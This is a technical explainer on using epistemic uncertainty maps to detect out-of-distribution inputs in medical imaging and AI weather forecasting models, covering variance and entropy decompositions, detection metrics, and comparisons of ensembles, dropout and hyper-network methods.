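# Epistemic uncertainty as a detector of out-of-distribution inputs in medical imaging and weather models

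## What do "epistemic uncertainty" and "out-of-distribution" mean?

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned. More suitable training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the task itself, so more training data does not remove it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution than the training data, for instance a scan showing a metal implant when no training scan contained metal. Researchers in medical imaging and weather forecasting hope to use epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs, because high epistemic uncertainty may mean that the input contains something the training data lacked.

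Neural networks need a detector for out-of-distribution inputs because they return an answer for any input of the right shape. *UQMIA* (Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, points out that a standard classifier gives confidence scores to every image, including images far from anything in its training set, so a high score is no evidence that an image resembles the training data. Models that produce whole images have the same weakness, and their mistakes can look realistic.

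### Three tasks

A computed tomography (CT) scanner passes X-rays through the body from many directions, and software reconstructs a cross-sectional image from the measurements. This is hard with few directions because many different images would have produced nearly the same measurements. Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024) simulated this problem with 1,200 lung images in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*. They computed what a scanner would record from only 45 views, added noise, and used the classical reconstruction formula to turn the result into a poor image. They then trained a network on 1,000 pairs of original and poor images to recover the good image from the poor one. Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) study a closely related task in *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*. Their model takes a CT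 scan made without contrast dye and generates the scan that the dye would have given.

Segmentation means marking which pixels, or voxels in a three-dimensional scan, belong to an organ or a tumour. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues trained one network on chest CT scans to outline nodules and another on MRI scans to outline vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve between the ear and the brain.

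A forecasting model takes maps of the atmosphere, with one value of temperature, wind or pressure at each grid point, and predicts the maps for some hours or days later. The usual training data is ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Such reconstructions, called reanalyses, are produced by data assimilation, which merges scattered and irregular observations with a background forecast (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*). The "truth" from which these models learn is therefore partly the product of a model. Chan and colleagues used 1,240 ERA5 maps of January air temperature near the ground, at six-hour intervals, from 2009 to 2018. Their network predicted the next map from the current one.

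The output in all these cases is an image or a grid, so a method can assign an uncertainty to each point. Plotting these values as an image gives an uncertainty map.

### Noise, ignorance and the line between them

In the 45-view scan, the missing views and the noise leave the exact brightness of a small structure uncertain. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because a million more training scans would not add views to this scan or remove its noise. If the patient also has metal implants along the spine and no training image showed metal, the appearance of the implants is uncertain too, because the training data did not determine how the network should render them. This part is epistemic, and training on scans of patients with implants would reduce it.

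In the forecast, temperature varies more over land than over the sea because water has a higher specific heat. As expected, all three methods that Chan and colleagues compared gave lower aleatoric uncertainty over the ocean than over North America. To test epistemic uncertainty, they added an artificial hot spot over northeastern Canada, unlike anything in their maps from ten Januaries.

More data reduces this uncertainty only if it includes the kind of input the model has seen too little of. Another ten thousand scans without metal would leave the implant as unfamiliar as before. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give the example of a training set with 100 dogs and one cat, where adding more cats would reduce the uncertainty about cats. The notes also list as an epistemic source a model whose structure does not fit the process that generated the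 data, and in that case a better model would help too.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Chan and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible *for a given measurement process*. Changing the process, for example by taking 200 views instead of 45, removes some of it. Chan and colleagues suggest that epistemic uncertainty could guide the placement of new weather stations, whereas Almeida and colleagues link the value of new observations to uncertainty inherited from the observing system, which they associate with the aleatoric part. The two views seem compatible, because a new station changes the measurement process, making the starting state of every later forecast more accurate, and also adds to the archive from which future models learn. Readers of a weather map labelled "epistemic" therefore need to know what its makers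 held fixed.

Many different settings of a network's internal weights fit a limited training set about equally well. These plausible models must roughly agree on inputs like the training data, because training pushed each of them towards the same answers, but it did not do so for unfamiliar inputs. The hypothesis under test is therefore that disagreement among plausible models should rise on unfamiliar input and, in a map, at the unfamiliar pixels. Researchers can measure this disagreement by running an ensemble, meaning several models or several sets of weights, on the same input.

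This is expected but not guaranteed, because ordinary training does not require models' predictions to differ on any input. There is also a practical reason to test it on OOD inputs, which is that the true epistemic uncertainty of a real scan or forecast is unknown. Chan and colleagues therefore insert an abnormality at a known place and check whether the uncertainty map marks it.

### Four things that go by the name OOD

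The literature applies the one label to rather different situations, and a method that copes with one of them may be useless for another.

Some inputs are out-of-distribution because an otherwise normal image contains a foreign object. The spinal implants are a synthetic example, and stents, the tubes that surgeons place inside arteries to hold them open, are a real one. The training data of Ou and colleagues contained no stents, but 1,575 of the 5,950 image slices in their external test set contained them. Because only a small region of such an image is very unusual, a map of uncertainty should be more useful than a single number for the whole image.

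With a new scanner or protocol, the anatomy is familiar but the whole image looks slightly different. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between an input and its right answer, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as the common causes in medical imaging. Image artefacts are a similar case. The MedOOD benchmark, described in *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025), simulates several, including the blur from a moving head and the stripes that a faulty radio pulse leaves in an MRI scan.

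Some inputs are out-of-distribution because they come from a new population or body region. Vasiliuk and colleagues tested their chest model on scans of COVID-19 patients, livers and heads, and their brain model on scans of glioblastomas (malignant brain tumours) and healthy brains. Such inputs vary greatly in their distance from the training data. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a collection of benchmarks, separates near-OOD inputs from far-OOD ones. For a model trained on MRI scans of healthy people and Alzheimer's patients, brains with stroke lesions are near and hearts and abdomens are far.

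An input can be out-of-distribution because it contains a value beyond the training range. The standard example is record-breaking weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) counts a temperature as a record if it exceeds the ERA5 maximum of 1979–2017 for the same grid cell, month and hour. Such a record is a new value of a familiar quantity, and it is new only locally. An unprecedented temperature for London in July may be routine in Seville, in which case the training data will contain many examples of it.

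These divisions are not clear-cut. Gutbrod and colleagues classify scans from a withheld scanner as "covariate-shifted in-distribution", whereas Vasiliuk and colleagues call a change of scanner OOD, though both want detectors to flag it. Real data sets also tend to differ in several ways at once. The healthy brain scans in the Vasiliuk study came from other manufacturers' scanners and lacked the contrast agent present in the training scans, so a detector that flags them may be responding to the scanner rather than the absence of a tumour.

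### Unfamiliar input, correct output

An OOD input does not always cause an error. The quality of a model's outline is usually measured with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and reference outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. The score ranges from 0 for outlines that don't overlap to 1 for identical outlines. For example, if a model marks 100 voxels, a radiologist marks 80, and 60 voxels are marked by both, the score is 120/180, or about 0.67.

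A second paper, *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023), reports that a simple method based on the histogram of image brightness perfectly separated scans made on an unfamiliar MRI scanner from those made on familiar ones. Yet the Dice score for tumour outlines on the unfamiliar scans fell by only 0.03, so flagging those scans would have done little for the patient. For lung nodules, a change of scanner lowered the Dice score by 0.32. Knowing that a scanner is new therefore doesn't predict how much worse the outlines will be.

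A healthy brain has no tumour to outline, so the correct segmentation is empty. Vasiliuk and colleagues note that segmentation models often return this, so rejecting such a scan as OOD can discard a correct result.

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI weather ensembles on the heat records of 2022 and counted how often the observed temperature was higher than every ensemble member's forecast. This happened for 9–17% of records with one system and 11–21% with the other, depending on how far ahead the forecast looked, compared with 39–45% for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. This test is lenient, because a record isn't counted if even one member reaches it, but it shows that locally unprecedented heat often fell within the AI ensembles' range. Zhang and colleagues (2026) had earlier found the opposite, that AI models underestimate record heat more than physics-based models do. Wessel and colleagues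 attribute that finding to the use of single-valued AI forecasts, which are designed to predict the average of the possible outcomes and so mute the extremes.

A model can also do poorly on familiar inputs. The lung-nodule model reached a Dice score of only 0.50 on ordinary test scans from its own training source, which were in-distribution by construction. Whether an input is unfamiliar and whether the model gets it wrong are therefore separate questions, and a study showing that uncertainty tracks one has not shown that it tracks the other. Vasiliuk and colleagues even propose that a sample should count as abnormal only if it changes the model's performance.

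### Scoring a detector

To flag a whole scan as OOD, a method must reduce its uncertainty map to one number, often the average over all voxels. This number is the OOD score, and the method flags the scan when the score passes a threshold. Two metrics describe how well such scores separate OOD inputs from normal ones.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) describes AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as the chance that a positive example gets a higher score than a negative one. Here, the positive example is a random OOD input and the negative one is a random in-distribution input. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Below 0.5, OOD inputs tend to be scored as *more* familiar than in-distribution ones.

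The miss rate at 5% false alarms is the share of OOD inputs that a detector fails to flag when its threshold is set to flag 5% of normal inputs. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random misses 95%. Vasiliuk and colleagues prefer this measure. OOD scans should be rare in a clinic, so a usable detector has to pass nearly all normal scans, whereas AUROC also counts performance at thresholds that would reject far too many of them.

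An example with ten inputs shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose five normal scans have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and five OOD scans have scores of 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

- For AUROC, compare every OOD scan with every normal one, which makes 25 pairs. The OOD scans with 5, 6 and 7 each beat four normal scans, and those with 9 and 10 beat all five. That is 22 wins out of 25, so AUROC is 0.88.
- For the miss rate, at least 95% of five normal scans must pass, which means all five. The threshold therefore has to sit just above 8. The OOD scans with 5, 6 and 7 slip through, and the miss rate is 60%.

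An AUROC of 0.88 seems fairly good, but this detector misses three in five strange scans. Both figures are imperfect only because one normal scan has a score of 8. Without that scan, the AUROC would be 1 and the detector would miss no strange scans. The rule would have allowed one exception among 20 normal scans, but in a small test set a single scan can change the miss rate a lot.

Even when the AUROC is close to 1, uncertainty misranks some inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty separated the two with an AUROC of 0.97, but the network still assigned very low uncertainty to some clothing images and high uncertainty to some malformed digits.

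Papers usually report the miss rate as FPR95 or FPR@95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". These papers count *normal* inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector misses, not a false alarm. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), for example, defines the figure as the probability that an OOD example passes as in-distribution when the true positive rate is 95%. Other papers count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the ten-scan example, this second definition requires a threshold just below 5, which flags one normal scan in five. The same scores therefore give an FPR95 of 60% under the first definition and 20% under the second.

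*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) traces both versions through studies that cite one another and switch between them without saying so. Even a stated convention can mislead, as when Gutbrod and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class for AUROC but define their FPR@95 at the point where the detector correctly classifies 95% of the *normal* data.

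## How is an epistemic uncertainty map produced?

Most methods measure how much the output at each pixel varies across plausible sets of weights. But many image models give varying results even when the weights stay the same. A diffusion model, for instance, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using a measurement such as a poor CT image as a guide. Different starting noise leads to a slightly different reconstruction. Ideally this variation reflects the ambiguity of the measurement, which makes it aleatoric, so a method has to separate it from the variation between sets of weights.

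Ekmekci and Cetin, in *Quantifying Generative Model Uncertainty in Posterior Sampling Methods for Computational Imaging*, applied the following procedure to CT reconstruction in 2023, and Chan and colleagues use it too:

1. Draw M sets of weights.
2. Generate N predictions with each set, all for the same input.
3. At each pixel, average the N predictions from each set, which gives M averages.
4. Take the variance of those M averages. This is the epistemic uncertainty of the pixel.

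The same predictions also give the aleatoric uncertainty, which is the variance among the N predictions within a set, averaged over the M sets. Chan and colleagues used ten sets of weights and 100 predictions from each for their scans and weather maps, so each input required 1,000 predictions.

### Splitting the variance

The procedure rests on the law of total variance. If x is the prediction at a pixel and w is the set of weights that produced it, then

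Var(x) = Var[E(x | w)] + E[Var(x | w)]

The epistemic part, Var[E(x | w)], is the variance of the averages, and the aleatoric part, E[Var(x | w)], is the average variance within a set.

In practice there are only finitely many predictions. Write xᵢⱼ for prediction j from weight set i, mᵢ for the average of set i, and m for the average of all the predictions. The estimates are

epistemic = (1/M) Σᵢ (mᵢ − m)²

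aleatoric = (1/M) Σᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)²

The two add up exactly to the variance of all M × N predictions. Each deviation xᵢⱼ − m equals (xᵢⱼ − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m). When the deviations are squared and summed, the cross terms cancel because deviations from a set's own average add up to zero.

Here are two pixels with three sets of weights and two predictions from each:

| | Ordinary pixel | Anomalous pixel |
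|---|---|---|
| Predictions | (20, 22), (20, 22), (21, 23) | (30, 32), (24, 26), (36, 38) |
| Average of each set | 21, 21, 22 | 31, 25, 37 |
| Overall average | 21.33 | 31 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.22 | 24 |
| Aleatoric variance | 1 | 1 |
| Total variance | 1.22 | 25 |

Every prediction differs from the average of its own set by 1, so the aleatoric variance is 1 at both pixels. The epistemic variance of the anomalous pixel is (0² + 6² + 6²)/3 = 24, about a hundred times that of the ordinary pixel. Repeating the calculation at every pixel gives the map. Some researchers, including Ekmekci and Cetin, plot the square root instead because it has the same units as the image. The two pixels would then have values of 0.47 and 4.9, so the anomaly would stand out less.

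The variance of the averages measures how much they differ from one another, not how far they are from the true value. If all three sets had averaged 31 at a pixel whose true value was 25, the epistemic variance would have been zero. *Position* (2025) argues that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete because they omit two kinds of error that stem from what the model has not learned. One arises when no setting of the model can represent the right answer, and the other is a bias that comes from limited data and the training procedure. In networks that learn to predict their own noise level, these errors increase the *aleatoric* estimate, because the network cannot separate its systematic errors from noise in the data.

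### The same split for classifiers

In segmentation, a network usually returns probabilities for each voxel, such as 90% tumour and 10% healthy tissue. The usual measure of uncertainty is then entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, set out the standard split:

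- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual predictions, known as the expected entropy.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between them. It equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, meaning how much one would learn about the predicted label by finding out which set of weights made the prediction.

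Suppose two networks both give a voxel a 50% chance of being tumour. The total uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69, and so is the expected entropy, so the epistemic part is zero. If one network gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, so the total is still 0.69. But each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, which leaves 0.37 for the epistemic part.

Mutual information ranks pixels somewhat differently from variance because it depends on disagreement relative to noise. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) relates the two for predictions that are roughly Gaussian with similar variances. The mutual information is then at most about ½ ln(1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance), which is 0.10 for the ordinary pixel above and 1.61 for the anomalous one. A third pixel with epistemic and aleatoric variances of 24 each would be as bright as the anomalous pixel on a variance map, but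 its mutual information would be at most about 0.35.

The entropy split also gives odd results when networks are very confident. Suppose four out of five networks predict with certainty that a voxel is healthy and the fifth puts the chance of tumour at 10%. The expected entropy is 0.065 and the mutual information is 0.033, so two thirds of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, although only one network gives tumour any probability. Christensen and colleagues show that, with few networks, some combinations of low aleatoric and high epistemic uncertainty are impossible whatever the networks predict, and that when both are close to zero, the aleatoric part must be larger. The affected region extends up to an aleatoric uncertainty of ln 2/M for M networks, or 0.14 for five, and shrinks as the ensemble grows.

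### How noise leaks into the epistemic map

The average of N predictions is only an estimate of what a set of weights would predict on average. Suppose set i would average μᵢ over infinitely many predictions, and its predictions vary around μᵢ with variance σᵢ². The average of N of them then differs from μᵢ by a random error with variance σᵢ²/N. These errors make the sets appear to disagree even when they have the same μᵢ. Since the errors are independent of the real differences, the variances add:

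expected variance of the averages = epistemic + aleatoric/N

(This holds if the variance of the averages is calculated with M − 1 in the denominator. With M, as in the estimates above, the whole right-hand side shrinks by a factor of (M − 1)/M.)

When the number of predictions per set, N, is small, this can reverse the ranking of pixels. For example, a familiar pixel at a noisy edge might have a true epistemic variance of 1 and an aleatoric variance of 16, while an unfamiliar pixel in a low-noise area has variances of 4 and 1. With two predictions per set, their expected values on the epistemic map are 9 and 4.5, so the familiar pixel ranks higher. With 100 predictions per set, the values are 1.16 and 4.01, and the unfamiliar pixel ranks higher, as it should.

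The correction is to estimate the leak and subtract it:

corrected epistemic variance = variance of the averages − aleatoric/N

Here both variances need the unbiased denominators, M − 1 for the averages and N − 1 within each set. For the anomalous pixel in the table, the variance of the averages becomes 72/2 = 36 and the aleatoric variance becomes 2, so the corrected value is 36 − 2/2 = 35. For the ordinary pixel it is 0.33 − 1 = −0.67, which is best read as zero because a true variance can't be negative. The three sets' averages for that pixel differ no more than chance would explain, so the 0.22 in the table is not evidence of epistemic uncertainty.

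*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five AI climate models, each run five times from slightly different starting conditions, with five physics-based models. Differences between runs of one model represent aleatoric uncertainty, and differences between the models' averages represent epistemic uncertainty. For monthly temperature over land, the AI models had a variance of 2.37 K² between runs and 0.73 K² between models. Because each average comes from only five runs, it contains noise that adds 2.37/5 = 0.47 K² to the variance between models, nearly two thirds of the AI models' apparent disagreement. Subtracting the same kind of noise for the physics-based models reduces their variance from 2.18 to about 1.61 K². Landsberg and colleagues leave this noise in their main results and correct for it in a supplement,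 where they find that the physics-based models still disagree more. The correction also widens the gap from a factor of three to a factor of about six.

Chan and colleagues used N = 100 predictions per set in their scan and weather experiments, so only 1% of the aleatoric variance leaks into the epistemic estimate. Even that can matter where the epistemic uncertainty is tiny. In their one-dimensional test, with a noise variance of 0.01 and 10,000 predictions per set, the smallest epistemic estimate was 1.83 × 10⁻⁶, and leaked variance would account for about 10⁻⁶ of that.

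The entropy split does not have this leak when each network returns its probabilities directly, because there is nothing to average within a set. Instead, its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is too low on average when the ensemble has only a handful of networks. With a single network, the average prediction is that network's prediction, so the epistemic part is zero even for inputs far from the training data. Christensen and colleagues correct for this bias with the jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with each network left out in turn and uses the change to extrapolate to a larger ensemble.

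Increasing N does not make up for having too few weight sets. A variance estimated from three averages is extremely rough. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) gives a confidence interval for it, assuming that results from different training runs are normally distributed. For the anomalous pixel, with its estimate of 36 from three sets, the 95% interval runs from about 10 to about 1,400. With ten sets, it would still run from roughly half the estimate to more than three times it. When Chan and colleagues used four or fewer weight sets on their weather map with the artificial hot spot, the epistemic map was too dark at the hot spot and too bright elsewhere. Both errors shrank as they increased the number of sets to 16. Too few predictions per set mainly affected the aleatoric map, which had irregular peaks when N was four or less.

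### Where the sets of weights come from

In Bayesian terms, the sets of weights should be random draws from the posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible setting of the weights given the training data. Nobody can calculate this distribution for a large network, so each method uses a substitute.

**Independently trained ensembles.** The most direct substitute is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Ekmekci and Cetin used five generative adversarial networks, which are image generators trained against a second network that judges their output. Each produced 128 reconstructions per scan, and training all five took about 50 hours on one graphics processor. Chan and colleagues call this method DPS-UQ but implement it with ten diffusion models, so their DPS-UQ results do not apply to Ekmekci and Cetin's networks.

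An ensemble represents the posterior with a few trained networks, giving each equal probability and all other networks none. This assumes that networks trained from different random starts differ about as much as the data allows. All members are trained on the same data, so their disagreement shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it would change with a different sample of patients. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* calls the variation due to chance in training "procedural" variance and treats it as only one component of epistemic uncertainty.

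Some evidence suggests that ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty, which by definition should shrink with more training data. Ekmekci and Cetin (2025), in *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging*, trained their CT ensemble on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 11,000 images. The average epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew.

**Monte Carlo dropout** extends dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch off random parts after training. Each random pattern gives a different thinned network, and these networks are used in place of the members of an ensemble. The method needs no extra training if the model was already trained with dropout.

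The pattern has to stay the same while a diffusion model generates its N predictions, or the variation between patterns would mix with the variation from the starting noise. To keep it the same, Chan and colleagues reset the random number generator to the same seed before each prediction, then use a new seed for the next set.

The dropout method relies on the assumption that thinned copies of one network differ as separately trained networks would. This is doubtful, because the amount of variation depends on a dropout rate that the designer chooses. If a single connection contributes c to the output, dropout at rate p sets that contribution to zero with probability p and otherwise scales it up to c/(1 − p), which keeps the average at c. The variance is c²p/(1 − p), which is 0.43c² at the rate of 0.3 that Chan and colleagues used and c² at the rate of 0.5 that Ou and colleagues used. Raising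 the rate from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore more than doubles the variance without any change in the training data. The relative values in a dropout map may still be informative, but the absolute values mean little.

**Bayesian hyper-networks.** A hyper-network is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Chan and colleagues' method, HyperDM, feeds eight random numbers into a hyper-network, which generates a complete set of weights for a diffusion model. New random numbers give new weights, so the user can draw any number of sets after one training run. Ou and colleagues call the method HyperDiff.

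To train it, Chan and colleagues take a pair consisting of a good image x and its measurement y, draw random numbers z, and let the hyper-network h generate the weights h(z). They add noise ε to the good image, which gives the noisy image xₜ at step t. The diffusion model s, running with the generated weights, then has to predict the noise. The loss is the squared error of this prediction:

L = ‖ε − s(xₜ, t | y, h(z))‖²

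This is the ordinary loss of a diffusion model, but training adjusts the hyper-network that outputs the diffusion model's weights instead of adjusting those weights directly. Training the hyper-network took about as long as training a single dropout model.

However, this loss doesn't reward variety. A hyper-network that ignored z and always generated the single best set of weights would do as well as any other, and its epistemic map would be black. Chan and colleagues argue that this collapse doesn't happen, because many sets of weights give plausible predictions, and more do when data is scarce. That explains why variety is possible, but not why training should preserve it or produce the right amount. The support for HyperDM therefore has to come from experiments. The hyper-network's size is another limitation, since its output layer usually has to grow with the number of weights it generates.

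The **last-layer Laplace approximation** starts from one trained network and estimates how far its weights could move before they fitted the training data noticeably worse. It approximates the posterior over the weights by a Gaussian centred on their trained values. The curvature of the loss determines the Gaussian's width. It is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data constrains the weights tightly there, and wide where the loss is flat. To keep the calculation manageable, the method does this only for the network's final layer and treats the weights in earlier layers as certain.

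Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, apply this to diffusion models. At each step the final layer now gives a variance for the predicted noise as well as the prediction itself, and BayesDiff carries this variance through to the finished image. If one step turns the current image xₜ into a·xₜ − b·ε plus fresh random noise of variance c, the variance of the next image is

a² Var(xₜ) − 2ab Cov(xₜ, ε) + b² Var(ε) + c

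Repeating this until the last step gives a variance for each pixel. The covariance between the image and the predicted noise has no simple formula, so Kou and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Some diffusion samplers add no fresh noise, so c is zero. When a sampler does add noise, part of the final map comes from that randomness rather than from uncertainty about the weights.

BayesDiff in effect draws new weights at every step. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same approximation but takes the more traditional approach of keeping the same weights for all steps, and reports better results. This may be because redrawing averages away much of the disagreement that the map should show. In a simplified calculation where weights cause an error of variance v in each of ten steps, the variance of the summed error is 10v if the errors are independent, but 100v if one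 set of weights causes the same error at every step.

The restriction to the final layer is probably the greater weakness. The method assumes that the earlier layers correctly turn the image into the features that the final layer uses, but an unfamiliar object may cause errors in those earlier layers. Ou and colleagues suggest that this explains BayesDiff's poor results in their comparison.

### Methods that leave the weights alone

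Some common uncertainty maps come from a single set of weights. Test-time augmentation makes slightly altered versions of the input, runs the model on each, reverses the alteration in each output and takes the variance across the outputs. Ou and colleagues made 400 versions of each CT slice by rotating it, rescaling it and enlarging the area around the aorta. Repeated sampling keeps the input fixed and varies only the diffusion model's starting noise, which they also did 400 times.

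Repeated sampling and test-time augmentation both use one set of weights, which gives only one average, and the variance of a single number is zero. Under the decomposition, therefore, neither method measures epistemic uncertainty. Repeated sampling estimates aleatoric uncertainty, assuming the model has learned the right distribution, while test-time augmentation measures sensitivity to small changes in the input. Chan and colleagues make the same objection to AI weather forecasts whose ensembles come from adding noise to a single model's starting conditions.

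Such methods may still react to unfamiliar inputs, because a model's output can become erratic on an image unlike any in its training data. They also have more in common with the other methods than one would expect from the names. Ou and colleagues describe their maps as the variance over all samples. For their ensemble (four models with 100 samples each) and for dropout (20 patterns with 20 samples each), this would be total uncertainty. HyperDM is the only method for which they say they used the epistemic part.

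Evidential networks also use one set of weights, but they learn to predict both kinds of uncertainty directly. The network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible answer distributions, rather than a single answer distribution. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), which applies the idea to Earth science, calculates the epistemic variance by dividing the aleatoric variance by a "virtual observation count". The network predicts this count, which is supposed to reflect how much relevant evidence the training data contained. This method needs only one run, but the network has to predict a low count for inputs unlike its training data, even though it was never trained to do so. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on everyday photographs and found evidential networks among the worst at detecting OOD images.

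### From a map to a score

Ou and colleagues tried four ways to turn a map into an OOD score: the mean of all pixels, the maximum, the 90th percentile (the value that 10% of pixels exceed), and the highest mean found by sliding a window of size 7 across the map. Kou and colleagues add up all the pixels, which ranks images of equal size exactly as the mean does.

The choice matters most when the anomaly is small. As an example, we can compare three epistemic maps of 128 × 128 pixels. The first has the ordinary value of 0.22 at every pixel except in an 8 × 8 patch, where an implant raises it to 24. The second comes from a normal scan that is slightly harder throughout, with 0.40 at every pixel. The third also comes from a normal scan and has 0.22 everywhere except at one stray pixel, which has 30.

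| Score | Small implant | Harder normal scan | Normal scan, one stray pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Maximum | 24 | 0.40 | 30 |
| 90th percentile | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Highest local average (7 × 7) | 24 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

Uncertainty is about a hundred times as high at the implant as around it, but this raises the mean by only 0.09 because the implant covers 0.4% of the image. Any threshold on the mean low enough to flag the implant would also flag the harder normal scan. The 90th percentile doesn't change, and wouldn't until the anomaly covered a tenth of the image. The maximum is high for the implant but higher for the stray pixel. Stray pixels are a real risk when there are few sets of weights, because each pixel's variance is then a rough estimate and the maximum is the largest of thousands of these estimates.

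Only the highest local average clearly ranks the implant first, partly because the window fits inside the implant. If the anomaly were a thin wire or much smaller than the window, the surrounding pixels would dilute the average again. The mean over the whole image would work better for an unfamiliar scanner that alters the whole image slightly, because it combines small increases that would not be noticeable in any single pixel.

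The choice of how to reduce a map to a single score can matter a lot on real scans. When Ou and colleagues used BayesDiff to detect slices containing stents, scoring each map by its mean gave an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance, while scoring the same maps by their maximum gave 0.82. For the other five methods, the choice changed the AUROC by at most 0.06. A poor detection result may therefore come from the score rather than the map, and anyone who picks the best of several scores after seeing the test results will overstate how well the method works.

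## Did the map reveal a synthetic hot spot and synthetic metal implants?

Two of the three methods that Chan and colleagues compared revealed the synthetic anomalies, but the evidence is one altered weather map and one altered scan. The implant test comes from Ekmekci and Cetin, who in 2023 inserted a metal implant into the spine in one lung scan and ran five networks on it. Chan and colleagues repeated the test with diffusion models and applied the same idea to a temperature forecast.

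### The two insertions

Chan and colleagues held out 200 of the 1,240 weather maps, each 128 × 128 pixels, for validation and testing. Each method forecast the next map from one containing the hot spot and reconstructed a randomly chosen lung image with metal inserted along the spine.

HyperDM, which uses a hyper-network to generate the weights, isolated the hot spot best in its epistemic map. The ensemble of ten separately trained diffusion models marked it less cleanly. Monte Carlo dropout missed it and marked parts of the central United States, where nothing was unusual. On the scan, HyperDM and the ensemble highlighted the implants about equally well, but dropout missed them.

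| | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten | HyperDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spot | Missed | Marked, less cleanly | Marked most cleanly |
| Implants | Missed | Marked | Marked |
| Forecast accuracy (PSNR, dB) | 31.34 | 32.83 | 33.15 |
| Reconstruction accuracy (PSNR, dB) | 30.25 | 34.95 | 35.16 |
| Training time on scans (minutes) | 47.0 | 441.1 | 48.5 |
| Time for 1,000 predictions (minutes) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

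PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the average squared error on a logarithmic scale, and higher is better. Chan and colleagues report that the ensemble's PSNR on scans was 15.5% higher than dropout's. That is a gap of 4.7 decibels, which means that dropout's squared error was about three times as large. HyperDM and the ensemble differ by only 5–8% in squared error, and on a second measure of image quality, structural similarity, the ensemble did slightly better on scans (0.89 against 0.87). The main difference between them is that HyperDM took about a ninth as long to train, because it trains one network instead of ten. It saves almost no time when making predictions, since every method still has to generate 1,000 of them per input.

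The forecasting model was very simple for its field, since its only input was a map of temperature near the ground, with no wind or pressure. If the PSNR was calculated using the full 103-kelvin range of the maps, HyperDM's typical error was about 2.3 K for a forecast only six hours ahead. It is unknown whether a hot spot would stand out as clearly in the epistemic map of an operational model, which takes in many variables at many heights.

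Dropout may have failed more because of this implementation than because of the method in general. Chan and colleagues switched off 30% of the inputs to every layer, and the poor reconstructions suggest that this damaged the network. Ekmekci and Cetin (2025) tried dropout on a different task, filling in missing pixels in images of handwritten digits. Adding new dropout layers after the convolutional layers made the results much worse, but using only the dropout layers already in the network reduced accuracy only slightly and improved the uncertainty estimates. Ou and colleagues later found dropout among the leading methods in a comparison that included real stents.

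### The number of weight sets

With four or fewer weight sets, HyperDM's epistemic map was too faint at the hot spot and too bright elsewhere. With only two sets, the map is a quarter of the squared difference between two average forecasts, so it is bright wherever those two happen to disagree. This is probably why ordinary regions looked uncertain. Part of the faintness at the hot spot may come from dividing by the number of sets when computing the variance, which halves the expected value for two sets but lowers it by only 6% for 16. But that would dim every pixel by the same factor, so it can't explain the bright patches elsewhere. Chan and colleagues show one map for each number of sets (2, 4, 8 and 16), and a different random draw of two or four sets might have produced a better or worse map.

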